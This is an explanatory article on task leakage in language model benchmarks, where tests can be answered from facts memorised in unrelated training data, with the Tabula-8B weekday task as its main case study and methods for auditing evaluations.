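# Task leakage in language model evaluations: when a test can be solved from facts memorised in unrelated training data

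## What task leakage is and how it differs from other contamination

Task leakage occurs when a model has never seen the test questions but has seen the facts that answer them in unrelated training data, and people read its score as evidence of more than memory. For example, an evaluator shows a language model the record of a workout dated 30 November 2021 and asks which day of the week it was. The model can work out "Tuesday" by calendar arithmetic, but it can also recall the answer because its training data paired that date with "Tuesday" many times in unrelated tables about late buses and power grids.

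### Training, scores and baselines

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, they run it over a very large body of text, much of it from the web, and adjust its weights to make it slightly better at predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more carefully chosen set, such as instructions paired with good replies. The model learns general skills this way, such as grammar or a method of adding numbers, but also particular facts, such as the wording of a famous speech, a president's birthday or the weekday of a certain date.

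A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, and a model's score is usually the share it gets right. People use the score to estimate how the model would do on similar questions, which works only if the model has not seen the benchmark questions before. Whoever set up a machine learning evaluation used to ensure this by specifying both the training set and the test set. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, explain that developers now choose their own training data and often keep it private, while other people write the tests and often publish them. Of the 30 models the paper examines, only 9 came with enough information for an outsider to judge how much test data had got into training.

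A score also needs something to stand against. The majority baseline is the accuracy one would reach by giving the most frequent answer every time, and lift is what the model adds to that, in percentage points:

lift = accuracy − majority baseline

Gorla and Puduppully (2026), in *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models*, describe a stroke-prediction dataset on which a model reached 94.9 percent accuracy. Always giving the more common answer also reaches 94.9 percent, so the model's lift over that baseline is zero. Lift corrects for guessing the common answer, but not for memorisation. If a test asked for the weekday of workouts spread evenly over the week, a model that had memorised every weekday would show a lift of nearly 86 points.

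### How developers clean training data

Most cleaning of training data looks for copies of test items. Developers usually drop any training document that shares a long enough n-gram, a run of n consecutive words or tokens, with a test item. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) traces this practice to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Thresholds vary by developer. *Beyond Rephrasing* (2026), a paper on synthetic textbooks as training data, removes a document if it shares a single run of 13 words with a test item, and acknowledges that this catches only verbatim overlap. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the report on a family of open models, describes a check that uses runs of 8 tokens, gives rare runs more weight than common ones, and applies a stricter standard to short test items. Even in the part of the training data with the highest match rate, only 0.026 percent of documents matched.

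Tables call for a variant. Row-level deduplication removes a training row when its values match those of a test row.

Newer pipelines compare meaning as well as wording. For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), Nvidia's developers first picked out training samples that resembled a benchmark question, partly using embeddings (lists of numbers that place texts of similar meaning close together), and then had a language model judge each candidate. They removed 20,671 samples, about 0.09 percent of the post-training data, which matched 6 percent of the benchmark questions. This method can catch matches that string matching misses, but it still compares training samples with test questions. Some developers deliberately use narrower filters. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) reports a filter that removed only likely copies of individual test prompts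 and kept training prompts of the same general type; it removed 27 of 12,999. A clean result from any such check is only as reliable as the method and data access behind it, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, recommends that evaluators report clean results as dependent on both.

### Three conditions

The name "task leakage" comes from Gorla and Puduppully, who were re-examining Tabula-8B. This is a tabular language model, meaning a language model trained further on tables written out as text, so that it predicts one column from the others. Its training corpus, T4, holds about 4 million public tables. They apply the name to an evaluation dataset that is absent from the training data although the training data makes the task trivial to solve, and their one worked case is a set of workouts with the weekday as the column to predict. Their description is informal. Spelled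 out, it comes to three conditions:

1. The test items are absent from the training data.
2. The associations that answer the items are present in the training data.
3. Whoever reports the score presents it as evidence of an ability other than recall.

An association is a key and an answer that occur together in text or in a table. The key is the part of a test item that determines the answer. In the weekday question, the key is the date, and changing the instructor or the length of the workout would not change the answer. An association is attested if it occurs at least once in the training data that somebody has searched. If most of a test's items have attested associations and the rest have none, the leak is partial.

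Whether memorised facts count as task leakage depends on the ability the test claims to measure. Tables of late buses do no harm to a quiz on how many dates a model knows by heart, but they undermine a test of calendar arithmetic, or of reasoning over tables, which is what the evaluators of Tabula-8B wanted to measure. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) states the principle for contamination in general: prior access to information becomes contamination when it lets a system reach its score by some means other than the claimed capability. The objection that recall is itself a kind of knowledge therefore applies to some tests but not others.

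All three conditions concern the data and the claim, not what went on inside the model. A model might still count days even if its training data gave the date with its weekday hundreds of times, or it might retain nothing of a pair that appeared once. Gorla and Puduppully write only that the weekday task *may* reduce to recall. Task leakage makes a score ambiguous, and further evidence is needed to show that recall produced it.

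### Why the usual filters miss it

An invented pair of records shows the difficulty. The test item is on the left, and the training data row is on the right.

| Test item | Training row |
|---|---|
| Rider: J. Marsh | Route: 38 |
| Workout date: 2021-11-30 | Reported: 2021-11-30 |
| Discipline: cycling | Cause: signal fault |
| Length: 45 | Delay: 12 |
| Workout day: ? | Weekday: Tuesday |

Sequence matching would miss this overlap, because the longest run that the two records share is the date, which is one word or a few tokens. That is well short of 8 tokens or 13 words, and short of the 50 characters that OpenAI required for GPT-4. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) lists the 50-character rule among the published methods. If a developer lowered the threshold until the date triggered it, the filter would throw out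 every invoice, news report and log file that bears the date, most of which give no weekday.

Row matching also misses the leak, because the test item and the training row share only one value and their other values are unrelated. A program that searches the training data for the workout correctly finds no match. A pipeline with embeddings and a judge would probably miss the row too, because a delayed bus and a bicycle session are not close in meaning and neither record derives from the other.

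Under some formal definitions, the record of a late bus counts as clean training data. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) divides training data into a clean part, which is unrelated to the benchmark, and a contaminating part, with levels that range from exact copies of test items to paraphrases of them.

### Neighbouring problems

The words "leakage" and "contamination" have no settled meanings. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) uses "leakage" for any information the model should not have had, and "contamination" for the narrower case where the benchmark itself is in the training data. "Contamination" is also used more broadly, for any training data that makes a score a poor measure of the ability it is meant to measure. Task leakage is one kind of contamination in this broader sense. The table applies the related terms to the weekday test.

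| Term | What would help the model in the weekday test |
|---|---|
| Task leakage | Training rows about buses or power grids that pair the same dates with their weekdays |
| Train-test overlap | The workout records themselves in the training data, with or without the weekday |
| Label exposure | The workout records in the training data with the weekday filled in |
| Soft contamination | The same workout question in the training data, in other words |
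| Target leakage | A column in the prompt that someone computed from the weekday, such as "weekend: no" |
| Task contamination | Solved examples of the weekday task in the pretraining data |
| Training on the test task | Practice at predicting a column in the same question format, on other tables |

Train-test overlap is the oldest concern and still a current one. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a test in which base models (models after pretraining, before any tuning for chat) answered a benchmark question and then kept writing. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out other items from the same test set that were not in its input. It reproduced 96 percent of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, including the reference solutions. When every leaked item was marked wrong, its average score over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6. This kind of recitation reveals overlap but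 cannot reveal task leakage, because in task leakage the model has no test item to recite.

Label exposure is overlap that includes the answers. Gorla and Puduppully found in T4 all 753 rows of a dataset on women's participation in the labour force, with the column to be predicted filled in. A search for the records found them even though some column names differed slightly (k618 for kids618). Under task leakage, the training data contains the answer without the test record.

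Reworded duplicates of test items are closer to task leakage. Spiesberger and colleagues call it soft contamination when a training example has the same logical core as a test item but different wording, so that learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. They searched the post-training data of Olmo 3, an open model, and a 1 percent sample of its pretraining data. Every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one such duplicate, as did 76 percent of the problems they took from the programming-contest site CodeForces. None of the published cleaning methods they tried removed more than 6.5 percent of the duplicates.

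They also fine-tuned Olmo 3 on reworded duplicates of half of MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles told as stories, and its score on the *other* half rose from 66 percent to between 86 and 88 percent. Fine-tuning on texts that merely resembled the puzzles left it between 65 and 69. Reworded duplicates therefore give a model practice that carries over to other items in the same benchmark. A bus record gives no such practice, and the date and weekday it contains only answer questions about that date. The two kinds of contamination may still overlap, because the language models that judged the duplicates were also instructed to accept a training example that supplies the insight needed for the test problem, and on a generous reading a date with its weekday does that.

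Target leakage occurs when a table or prompt contains a column that was derived from the answer and will be missing in real use, regardless of what the model was trained on. In *Support-Set Target Leakage in Relational Foundation Models during In-Context Learning*, Upendra, Dorais and colleagues (2026) added such columns to the labelled examples that a model receives at test time and left them out of the rows it had to predict. On one of three databases, the model's F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy from 0 to 1, dropped from 0.67 to 0.50, apparently because the model had relied on the missing columns. An evaluator can find target leakage by inspecting the table, but not task leakage, because the leaked facts are in the training data.

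Task contamination, unlike task leakage, requires examples of the tested task in the pretraining data. Li and Flanigan (2024), in *Task Contamination*, use the term for pretraining data that includes training examples of the task, meaning inputs of the tested kind together with their labels. This undermines any claim to a zero-shot or few-shot result, which assumes that the model has seen no examples of the task, or only a handful. They ran 12 models on 17 tasks and compared datasets released before a model's training data was collected with datasets released afterwards. Models beat the majority baseline more often on the older datasets, and where contamination was impossible they rarely beat it by a statistically significant margin. The models date from 2023 or earlier, so the result is weak evidence about current systems, and Li and Flanigan warn that comparisons over time also reflect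 other changes.

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) describe a practice even further removed from individual test items. They use "training on the test task" for any use, during training, of knowledge about how the evaluation will look, such as including question-and-answer templates in the pretraining data. They insist that this is not malpractice, but it does distort comparisons. Among 56 base models, those trained after November 2023 led the older ones by 7 points on MMLU, a test of world knowledge, and by 19 on GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems, at equal pretraining compute. After the researchers fine-tuned all 56 on the same task data, the gap shrank to about half a point on each test. The newer models had led because they were more familiar with the kind of question, and fine-tuning removed that advantage.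 Fine-tuning all models on weekday questions would presumably not remove the advantage from task leakage, because a model that had memorised the dates would retain them.

The name "task leakage" is recent and not yet standard. Angulo and colleagues, writing some months after Gorla and Puduppully, sort contamination into five types, none of them called task leakage. Their "direct" type is the test item itself in any form, their "distributional" type is the pattern that the items follow, and their "acquired" type is an answer that the system obtains during the test. The weekday case is closest to the other two types, but fits neither well. In "derivative" contamination, the training data contains the documents from which somebody wrote the item, but nobody wrote the workout question from bus tables. In "temporal" contamination, it contains the later event that settled the answer, but no later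 event decided that 30 November 2021 was a Tuesday. This is awkward for their argument that item, source, outcome and population are the only things training data can be about in relation to a test item, although they add that the argument covers only the space it defines. They also class Li and Flanigan's "task contamination" as temporal, which shows that the labels are still unsettled.

*Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) describes a related idea without naming it. Even after exact deduplication, a model may have seen neighbouring information that is enough to point to the right answer. The paper's examples are paraphrases, fragments of solutions and records of discussions, all about the test question itself. Evaluators looking for earlier work on task leakage will have to search under several names.

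## The weekday task in the Tabula-8B evaluation

Gorla and Puduppully found the weekday problem while checking the broader claim that a language model trained on enough tables learns to make predictions about tables it has never seen. The claim came from Gardner, Perdomo and Schmidt (2024), who introduced Tabula-8B in *Large Scale Transfer Learning for Tabular Data via Language Modeling*. Gorla submitted the first version of the re-examination, *The Illusion of Generalization*, on 3 February 2026, and the machine learning conference ICML lists it among its papers for that year.

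### Tabula-8B and its training tables

Standard tools for prediction from tables, such as XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, are trained from scratch on each table. They need labelled rows from that table before they can predict anything. Gardner and colleagues wanted a model that could make predictions with only a few solved rows in its prompt, or with none. They fine-tuned Llama 3-8B, an open language model from Meta, on T4, a dataset they built by filtering TabLib. TabLib is a public collection of 627 million tables from GitHub and from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. Among other things, the filters removed tables that contained program code and columns with the same value in every row. About 4 million tables remained, with 2.1 billion rows and roughly 100 billion tokens.

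Gardner and colleagues then tested the model on 329 datasets from five benchmarks. Without any solved rows, Tabula-8B was on average 17 points more accurate than random guessing. With 1 to 32 solved rows, it beat XGBoost and another specialised method, TabPFN, by 5 to 15 points when they had the same number.

Gardner and colleagues knew that T4 might contain some of the test tables, since both came from the public web. They flagged a dataset as possibly contaminated if some T4 table contained every one of its column names, which was true of 102 of the 329 datasets. Accuracy was lower on the flagged datasets than on the others, both for Tabula-8B and for the rival methods, and they concluded that they had no clear evidence that contamination had affected the results. They suspected that many of the flags were false alarms caused by common column names such as "Date" and "Open".

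### How a row becomes a prompt

Gardner and colleagues used one template to write out every table row as text. It names the column to predict and lists the possible answers, gives every other column a short sentence of its own, and ends with a question and the same list of answers. A workout row would come out roughly like this:

> Predict the value of Workout_Day: Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday, Thursday, Friday, Saturday, Sunday. The Workout_Date is 11/30/2021. The Instructor is Ally Love. The Class is 30 min Ride. What is the value of Workout_Day? Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday, Thursday, Friday, Saturday, Sunday.

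A special marker then closes the input, and the model should continue with "Tuesday". The evaluator puts other rows of the same table before this one as examples, with their answers filled in.

The training rows had the same form. For each T4 table, a program picked a target column at random from those that met certain rules. Date columns could never be the target, but a weekday column could. The program favoured categorical columns over numeric ones by nine to one. Training adjusted the model based only on its predictions of the target.

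Suppose a T4 table of transit delays has columns for the date, the weekday, the line and the type of incident. If the program picked the weekday as the target, the model was trained on almost exactly the workout question, with a transit line in place of the instructor. If it picked the type of incident, the date and the weekday were both in the input, and the model was not directly trained to predict one from the other. Somebody searching T4 for the date and its weekday could not tell these cases apart.

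In the first kind of table, a row with the weekday as its target gives the weekday of one particular date. It is also a solved example of the weekday task, which is what Li and Flanigan mean by task contamination. From many such rows, a model could learn a long list of dates with their weekdays, or some method of working the weekday out.

### The re-evaluation

Gorla and Puduppully chose Tabula-8B because they regarded it as the leading open model of its type, and because its developers had released the weights, the test datasets and the training corpus, which made it possible to search the corpus. They say their criticism concerns habits across the field. They also surveyed five other papers on language models for tables and found none that had analysed contamination.

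The tests used UniPredict, the largest of the five benchmarks. Its datasets come from Kaggle, a site where people share data, and have descriptive column names such as Workout_Day. Four of the 169 datasets would not run. The remaining 165 consist of 64 with two possible answers, 55 with several categories, and 46 quartile tasks, in which the original target is a number and the model must choose which of four ranges it falls in. Every prompt contained four example rows with their answers.

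Tabula-8B's average accuracy was 63.4 percent and its average lift was 14.6 points. The median lift was about 33 points on the quartile tasks, 2.5 on the two-answer tasks and slightly below zero on the tasks with several categories. On 65 of the 165 datasets, the model did no better than the majority baseline. The weekday task is one of those with several categories, but the model was right 99.4 percent of the time on it, a lift of 78.2 points.

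Gorla and Puduppully then searched T4, which consists of about 150 zip archives, or chunks, containing millions of files. They did not have the resources to search all of it for every dataset, so they concentrated on the ten with the highest accuracy, where contamination would most weaken the claim of generalisation.

| Dataset | Type of task | Accuracy (%) | Lift (points) | Reported finding in T4 |
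|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bundesliga seasons | Two answers | 100.0 | 41.2 | None |
| Women's labour force | Two answers | 99.6 | 42.8 | All 753 records, with answers |
| Udemy courses | Categories | 99.5 | 67.9 | None |
| Peloton workouts | Categories | 99.4 | 78.2 | No records, but a date with its weekday in other tables |
| Bitcoin price | Quartile | 99.1 | 72.9 | Sample records, with the target price |
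| Netflix, Bitcoin-USD, Yahoo and Tesla prices | Quartile | 98.8 to 99.0 | 70.7 to 73.5 | Sample records, with the target price |
| Pokémon | Categories | 99.0 | 85.0 | All 98 records checked, with answers |

They count eight of the ten as contaminated and sort the findings into three forms: complete overlap, records repeated with their labels, and task leakage. The count is not evidence that contaminated datasets score higher than clean ones, because they did not search systematically for the low-scoring datasets, and T4 may contain many of those too. Gardner and colleagues' column-name check had flagged 50 of the 169 UniPredict datasets, so at least 40 of those flagged were outside the top ten.

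### Test records in T4

The task in the labour force dataset is to predict whether a woman was in paid work or looking for it. The 753 rows that Gorla and Puduppully found in T4 are all in a single archive. For example, row 728 describes a 41-year-old woman with three children aged 6 to 18, and the T4 copy has the same values and the answer, "no". The copy uses "yes" and "no" for the answers instead of the test's 1 and 0. Its column names also differ, so the column-name check would have missed it. Unless another copy kept the original names, the check would have classed a fully leaked dataset as clean.

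Yet even here, Tabula-8B had seen the answers but may not have needed them, because the other columns are nearly enough to predict the weekday. In Gardner and colleagues' results for each dataset, XGBoost reached 98.6 percent on this task after training on 32 labelled rows.

The price datasets ask for the range in which a day's closing price falls, given the date and the day's other prices. Gorla and Puduppully traced two Bitcoin records in detail. The record for 27 May 2019 appears in three T4 archives and the one for 20 April 2021 in four, each time with the exact closing price. They show one matching record each for Netflix, Tesla and the two other series. A model that remembered the closing price could easily pick the right range. It could also do so easily without remembering the price, because the prompt includes the adjusted closing price, which is usually the same number.

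In the Pokémon dataset, the model predicts a creature's main type, such as Water or Dragon, from its name and battle statistics. These names are common on the web, so to limit false matches, Gorla and Puduppully checked only the 98 creatures that a control model had got wrong. All 98 were in T4 with the correct type. Gorla and Puduppully list the dataset as a case of complete overlap, although 98 creatures are only about 12 percent of the test, judging by the control model's error rate. The creatures that the control model got right are probably in T4 too, in which case presence in T4 does not separate the hard cases from the easy ones.

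All these are cases of train-test overlap, which a good enough search for the test records can find. Such a search found none of the workout records.

### The search for the workouts

The Peloton dataset is one user's exercise log. Each row gives the date of a workout with details such as the class and the instructor, and the target is the day of the week. Gorla and Puduppully first searched T4 for workout IDs, timestamps and instructor names, which would identify a particular record. They found no matching record, which by the usual criteria would have ruled out contamination.

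They then searched T4 for the knowledge a model would need to answer. They took one date from the test set, queried for records that contained both "2021-11-30" and "Tuesday", and found 844 records in 24 of the archives.

| Source of the records | Records | Typical columns |
|---|---|---|
| Power grid monitoring | 637 | Time block, frequency, megawatts |
| Bus schedules | 91 | Transit date, block, stop, coordinates |
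| Transit delays | 38 | Line, location, incident, minutes lost |
| Mobile network statistics | 24 | Hour, dropped calls, connection attempts |
| Other | 54 | Prayer times, meal deliveries, various operating logs |
| **Total** | **844** | |

The query used a different date format from the test, which gives the date as 11/30/2021. Searching T4 for the date exactly as the test writes it would have found none of these records. The true number may be higher than 844, because the query would have missed tables that use the American format. A model that learned the pair from these records would also have to recognise that the two formats give the same day, which is probably not hard for a language model.

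### Records, tables and what the model saw

The 844 matches are records, meaning rows. Gorla and Puduppully count records in their appendix, but elsewhere they write of "hundreds of unrelated T4 tables" and of hundreds of datasets. They do not report the number of tables. There must be at least 24, one for each archive with a match, but there could be far fewer than 844, because three quarters of the records come from power grid monitoring in a single archive. The columns for time blocks suggest that a few tables contain many rows for the same Tuesday, one for each block of time.

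Gardner and colleagues trained Tabula-8B on only about 8 billion of T4's 100 billion tokens, and on no table more than once, so a record could be in T4 without the model having seen it. If training had drawn evenly on the corpus, it would have included about 68 of the 844 records by share of tokens, or around 10 by share of rows (40,000 steps of about 600 rows each make 24 million of T4's 2.1 billion rows). The real number could be far from both estimates, because including or missing one large power grid table would change the count by many records. Of the records the model did see, only those with the weekday as the target gave it direct practice at the task.

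Tabula-8B could also have learned that 30 November 2021 was a Tuesday before it trained on T4. Meta had trained the base model, Llama 3-8B, on more than 15 trillion tokens, which it has not published, and many web pages print a date beside its weekday. One of the control models in the re-evaluation, which Puduppully has released as part of *TLM Illusion*, never trained on T4 and still scored 94.2 percent on the workouts.

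In Gardner and colleagues' 2024 results, Tabula-8B scored 98.4 percent on up to 128 test rows from the same dataset, with no solved rows in the prompt. XGBoost, trained on 32 labelled rows, scored 16.4 percent, barely above the 14.3 percent expected from guessing among seven days. With no examples in the prompt to learn from, Tabula-8B must have relied on something it learned in training, either memorised dates or a way of calculating weekdays. The scores alone do not show which.

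### One date out of many

The search covered one date, which Gorla and Puduppully call a sample pair. They report no other pairs and do not say how many different dates the test contains. Coverage, the share of test items whose association appears in T4, is therefore unknown for this dataset.

Recall from T4 could explain the whole score of 99.4 percent only if about 99 percent of the test rows had dates attested in T4. This assumes that the model knew the weekday of every attested date and guessed the most frequent weekday for the rest, which would be right about 21 percent of the time.

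Coverage that high is possible. One of the filters on T4 removed columns with only one value, so a table that kept its weekday column should contain at least two different weekdays, and therefore at least two dates. The grid, bus and network tables therefore probably pair many dates around late 2021 with their weekdays. Still, a workout log can span several years, and a date from a month with little coverage in T4 might have no match at all. Repeating the query for every date in the test would settle the question and take little work, but nobody has published the result.

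### What the authors conclude

Gorla and Puduppully conclude from the search that high scores on the contaminated datasets are not evidence of reasoning over tables, and that matching test rows against training rows is not enough to rule out contamination in a benchmark of tables. They consider task leakage especially worrying, partly because it could inflate the score on any task that can be solved by recalling widely repeated facts. Their advice to evaluators includes searching the training data for the underlying associations as well as the test records.

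The paper's main text says that Tabula-8B "may" have recalled the weekdays, but its wording is not always as careful. It also calls the task trivially solvable by memorisation, which is a statement about what the data makes possible. Puduppully (2026) went further in *A Tale of Two Audits*, an April talk with a slide that reads "the task is memorized even though no row is". The search supports only the "may", because it shows only that T4 contained the answer to at least one test question.

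They acknowledge that their search could find contamination but not rule it out, because it looked for particular patterns in a corpus too large to search completely. They expect that fuzzier matching would find more, and treat their findings as a lower bound. The two datasets in the top ten without a reported finding may therefore still be contaminated. They also describe extending their results from Tabula-8B to other models as a conjecture.

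Gardner and colleagues do not appear to have responded in print, and the weekday case has so far drawn little visible discussion. In their 2024 paper, they explained why contamination seemed to have no effect by noting that the model had trained on only part of T4 and suggesting that fine-tuning may be less prone to memorisation than pretraining. Both points apply to dates and weekdays as much as to whole records. Gardner and colleagues also relied on having removed duplicate rows, which does not protect against task leakage.

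The more recent *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (2026) uses a memorisation probe to separate capability from contamination, then tests several explanations for the models' weak results on tables. Only one explanation, the number of columns, was supported. Of nine prediction methods, only the language model got worse as columns were added. The weekday task depends on a single column, the date, so even if a model had calculated every weekday correctly, its results would have been little evidence of its ability to combine many columns.

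## Checking whether a task can be answered by recall

An audit for task leakage can begin before anyone runs the model or searches its training data. The evaluator writes down the ability that the score is meant to show, then lists every route by which a model could reach the right answer. Any route that bypasses the ability is a reason to doubt the score. Gorla and Puduppully recommend a check of this kind for all evaluations on tables, excluding any task that a model could solve by recalling facts, classifying a piece of text or drawing a simple inference from the input. They say the check also works for commercial models with secret training data. An outsider can list the routes for such a model, but they also recommend searching for the underlying facts, which an outsider cannot do on a secret corpus.

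The evaluator should write down the ability the task is meant to test before seeing the results, because it is easy to think of an ability that fits a score of 99 percent. The Tabula-8B evaluation was meant to test the ability to predict one column of an unfamiliar table from the others.

### Routes to the right weekday

The most direct way to answer by recall is lookup. A workout log that covers three years has at most 1,096 different dates, counting one leap day, so a model that had memorised the weekday of each could answer every question about it. A model that knew only the weekday on which each of the 36 months began could count forward from there. For example, 1 November 2021 was a Monday, so the 29th was too, and the 30th was a Tuesday.

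A model can also calculate the weekday with a formula. Christian Zeller published a well-known one in 1886, and Stockton (2008), in *On Rektor Chr. Zeller's 1886 Paper "Kalender-Formeln"*, gives it in English. For the Gregorian calendar, the weekday number h is the remainder after dividing this sum by 7:

q + ⌊26(m + 1) / 10⌋ + K + ⌊K / 4⌋ + ⌊J / 4⌋ − 2J

Here q is the day of the month, m the number of the month, J the first two digits of the year and K the last two. The half-brackets mean that one drops any fraction. January and February count as months 13 and 14 of the year before. A remainder of 1 means Sunday, 2 means Monday, and so on up to 0 for Saturday. For 30 November 2021, q is 30, m is 11, K is 21 and J is 20, which gives:

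30 + 31 + 21 + 5 + 5 − 40 = 52

Dividing 52 by 7 leaves 3, so the day was a Tuesday.

Each term tracks one way weekdays shift. An ordinary year is 52 weeks and one day, so a given date moves forward one weekday each year (K) and one more for each leap day (K / 4). The month term grows by 2.6 a month. After dropping fractions, it rises by 3 after a 31-day month and by 2 after a 30-day month, which are the days left over from four full weeks. The J terms correct for the centuries, most of which lack one leap day.

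*Calculating the day of the week* (Wang, 2014) gives a simpler method for mental arithmetic. It lists one date to remember in each month, and all twelve fall on the same weekday in any non-leap year. November's is the 12th, and the 30th is 18 days later. The year 21 adds 26 (five quarters of 21, rounded down) and the century adds nothing. The total is 44, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7, and 2 is Tuesday in Wang's numbering. People can quickly learn to calculate weekdays. *Savant syndrome has a distinct psychological profile in autism* describes an experiment in which even the control group reached about 75 percent accuracy after 35 minutes of training.

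A third way to find the weekday is to use the prompt, because each of the four solved rows before a question gave a date with its weekday. Suppose one of them was a workout on Thursday, 14 October 2021. 30 November is 47 days later, or six weeks and five days, so it is a Tuesday. The model would need to know only the lengths of the months, not a memorised weekday or a formula. If the rider had logged two workouts on one day, a solved row could even have the same date as the question, and the model could copy the answer. Tabula-8B did almost as well in Gardner and colleagues' evaluation without solved rows, where it could not have found the weekday this way.

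Some evaluations also let the model use tools to find the answer. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) describes a test environment in which the model can call a function that returns the weekday of any date. The environment's designers rate weekday questions about arbitrary dates as hard because working them out without a tool is unreliable. An evaluator who allows such tools has to include them when listing the ways a model could reach the answer.

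A model could also infer the weekday from the rider's habits, for example if one instructor's classes usually fell on a Thursday. This inference comes closest to what the Tabula-8B evaluation was meant to measure, because it combines several columns. It is probably also the least reliable, since XGBoost, which had little other information to use, barely beat guessing.

### The 28-year cycle

Between 1901 and 2099, a date falls on the same weekday every 28 years, so looking up the weekday for one year also gives it for others. Every fourth year in this period is a leap year, so over 28 years a date moves forward 28 weekdays for the years and 7 more for the leap days, which makes 35 days, or exactly five weeks. *Table-Based Encodings for Conway's Doomsday Algorithm* (Wollin, 2026) gives this as a one-line proof. For example, 30 November was a Tuesday in 1993 and 2021, and will be one in 2049.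 The pattern breaks at 1900 and 2100, which have no leap day.

A year's calendar can repeat sooner than that. There are only 14 possible calendars, because 1 January can fall on any of seven weekdays and the year may or may not be a leap year. The 2021 calendar repeats in 2027, 2038 and 2049.

A model that had memorised the weekday of every date in a 28-year span, or 10,227 pairs, could give the weekday of any date in two centuries by adding or subtracting multiples of 28 years. This complicates tests that use rare dates, because a date that never appears in the training data may share its weekday with one that appears often.

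The cycle also makes it harder to separate lookup from calculation. Wollin replaces most of the arithmetic with three small tables, which hold 4 entries for centuries, 12 for months and 16 for years. Someone who uses them looks up three numbers and adds. For an audit, asking what the training data must contain is more useful than classifying the method as lookup or calculation. Bus schedules and power grid logs can contain dates paired with weekdays, but they do not contain Wollin's tables.

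A person who knows many calendars may still be unable to use the cycle in which they repeat. In *An analysis of calendar performance in two autistic calendar savants*, Kennedy and Squire (2007) tested two people, DG and RN, who could name the weekday of a date without a calendar. DG was right on 93.7 percent of dates from 1985 to 2007, but on only 27.3 percent from 1979 to 1984 and 30.8 percent from 2008 to 2018. The years on which RN did well included all 14 possible calendars, but he was right on only 16.5 percent of dates from 2008 to 2020, close to the 14.3 percent expected from guessing.

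Kennedy and Squire also checked whether the two had memorised a few dates and counted from them. Counting should have made their answers slower and less accurate further from those dates. DG was better on the first and last day of a month, but his errors did not increase with distance from those days. Kennedy and Squire concluded that both had probably memorised the 14 calendars. An evaluator can use the same approach on a model, because each route on the list should produce a different pattern of errors.

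### Which route models seem to take

Recent evidence suggests that models often recall weekdays when they must answer immediately. In *Compute the Interactions, Not the Attributes*, Han and Liu (2026) asked language models for the weekday of 100 dates and for each date's name in the traditional Chinese 60-day cycle. Weekdays and Chinese day names both repeat in a fixed order, so a model that could count days from a known starting point could work out either. Without written reasoning, the models with at least 4 billion parameters got 34 to 84 percent of the weekdays right, but at most 4 percent of the Chinese day names.

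Han and Liu point to two further signs of recall. The answers were only 7 to 12 tokens long, which left no room for written steps. Depending on the model, 62 to 96 percent of the wrong answers were one day off, compared with the 33 percent expected from random errors. Neither sign is conclusive, because a model can do some arithmetic internally, and a calculation that misses a leap day is also one day off.

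The gap between weekdays and Chinese day names is better evidence, but it suggests only that models need some memorised dates. When the Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters reasoned in writing, at most 1 percent of their attempts contained a correct pair of a date and a Chinese day name, so they had no starting point from which to count. Models might need to memorise only a few dates and could count from those to the rest.

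When the same models could write out their reasoning, they named a weekday formula in 93 to 99 percent of their attempts. How a model reaches its answer may therefore depend on whether the test lets it reason in writing first. The Tabula-8B format did not allow this, because the weekday had to follow the question immediately.

### Warning signs

Before working through every route, an evaluator can look for four signs that recall is likely to work: a single field determines the answer, that field has few possible values, all of them public, people record the field together with the answer for many different purposes, and the model's accuracy is close to perfect. The table applies these signs to five of the datasets from the re-evaluation.

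| Task | Field that fixes the answer | Are its values public and few? | Who records the pair? | Tabula-8B's accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekday of a workout | Date | Yes, at most 1,096 in three years | Anyone whose log includes weekdays | 99.4 |
| Type of a Pokémon | Name | Yes, about 800 | Game guides, fan sites | 99.0 |
| Range of the Bitcoin price | Date, or another price from that day | Dates yes, one per day | Price archives | 99.1 |
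| Subject of a Udemy course | Title, through its meaning | Public, but open-ended | Course listings | 99.5 |
| Stroke | None | No, patients are private | Hospitals | 94.9 |

The third sign is the most specific to task leakage. Price archives exist to record prices such as Bitcoin's, so copies of the pair tend to be copies of the test record. Logs of every kind include weekdays for the reader's convenience, which is how T4 could contain 844 matching records, none of them workouts. Other pairs like a date and its weekday would be a postcode and its town, or a country and its currency.

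Near-perfect accuracy is the only sign that requires a score. Gorla and Puduppully advise reviewers to treat it as a reason for scrutiny when the dataset is common. Alone, it is weak evidence of recall, since some tasks are easy. A lower score is even weaker evidence against recall. If the training data covered half the dates in a test, recall could produce a middling score that attracted no attention.

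### Deleting every field but the key

An evaluator can test for the first sign in minutes, without running a model, by deleting everything in a test item except the suspected key and checking whether what remains still determines the answer. For example, a workout record reduced to "Workout date: 2021-11-30" still determines the weekday, but a patient record reduced to the patient's age doesn't determine whether the patient had a stroke.

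An evaluator with access to the model can run the shortened items and compare the scores. Removing the solved rows as well prevents the model from counting from an example. If accuracy stays near 99 percent, the instructor, the class and the other fields contributed nothing. As a control, the evaluator can delete only the date, which should reduce accuracy on the workouts to about the majority baseline of 21 percent. Gorla and Puduppully do not report either run.

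An unchanged score shows that the key is sufficient, but it does not distinguish lookup from calculation, because a model that calculates weekdays also needs only the date. A lower score might mean only that the shortened prompt differs from the full rows the model was trained on.

Researchers have used the same idea on models that answer questions about images. Joshi and colleagues (2026), cited by Gorla and Puduppully, found that up to 70 percent of benchmarks for such models were "blindly solvable", meaning solvable without the image.

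### Shortcuts that are not recall

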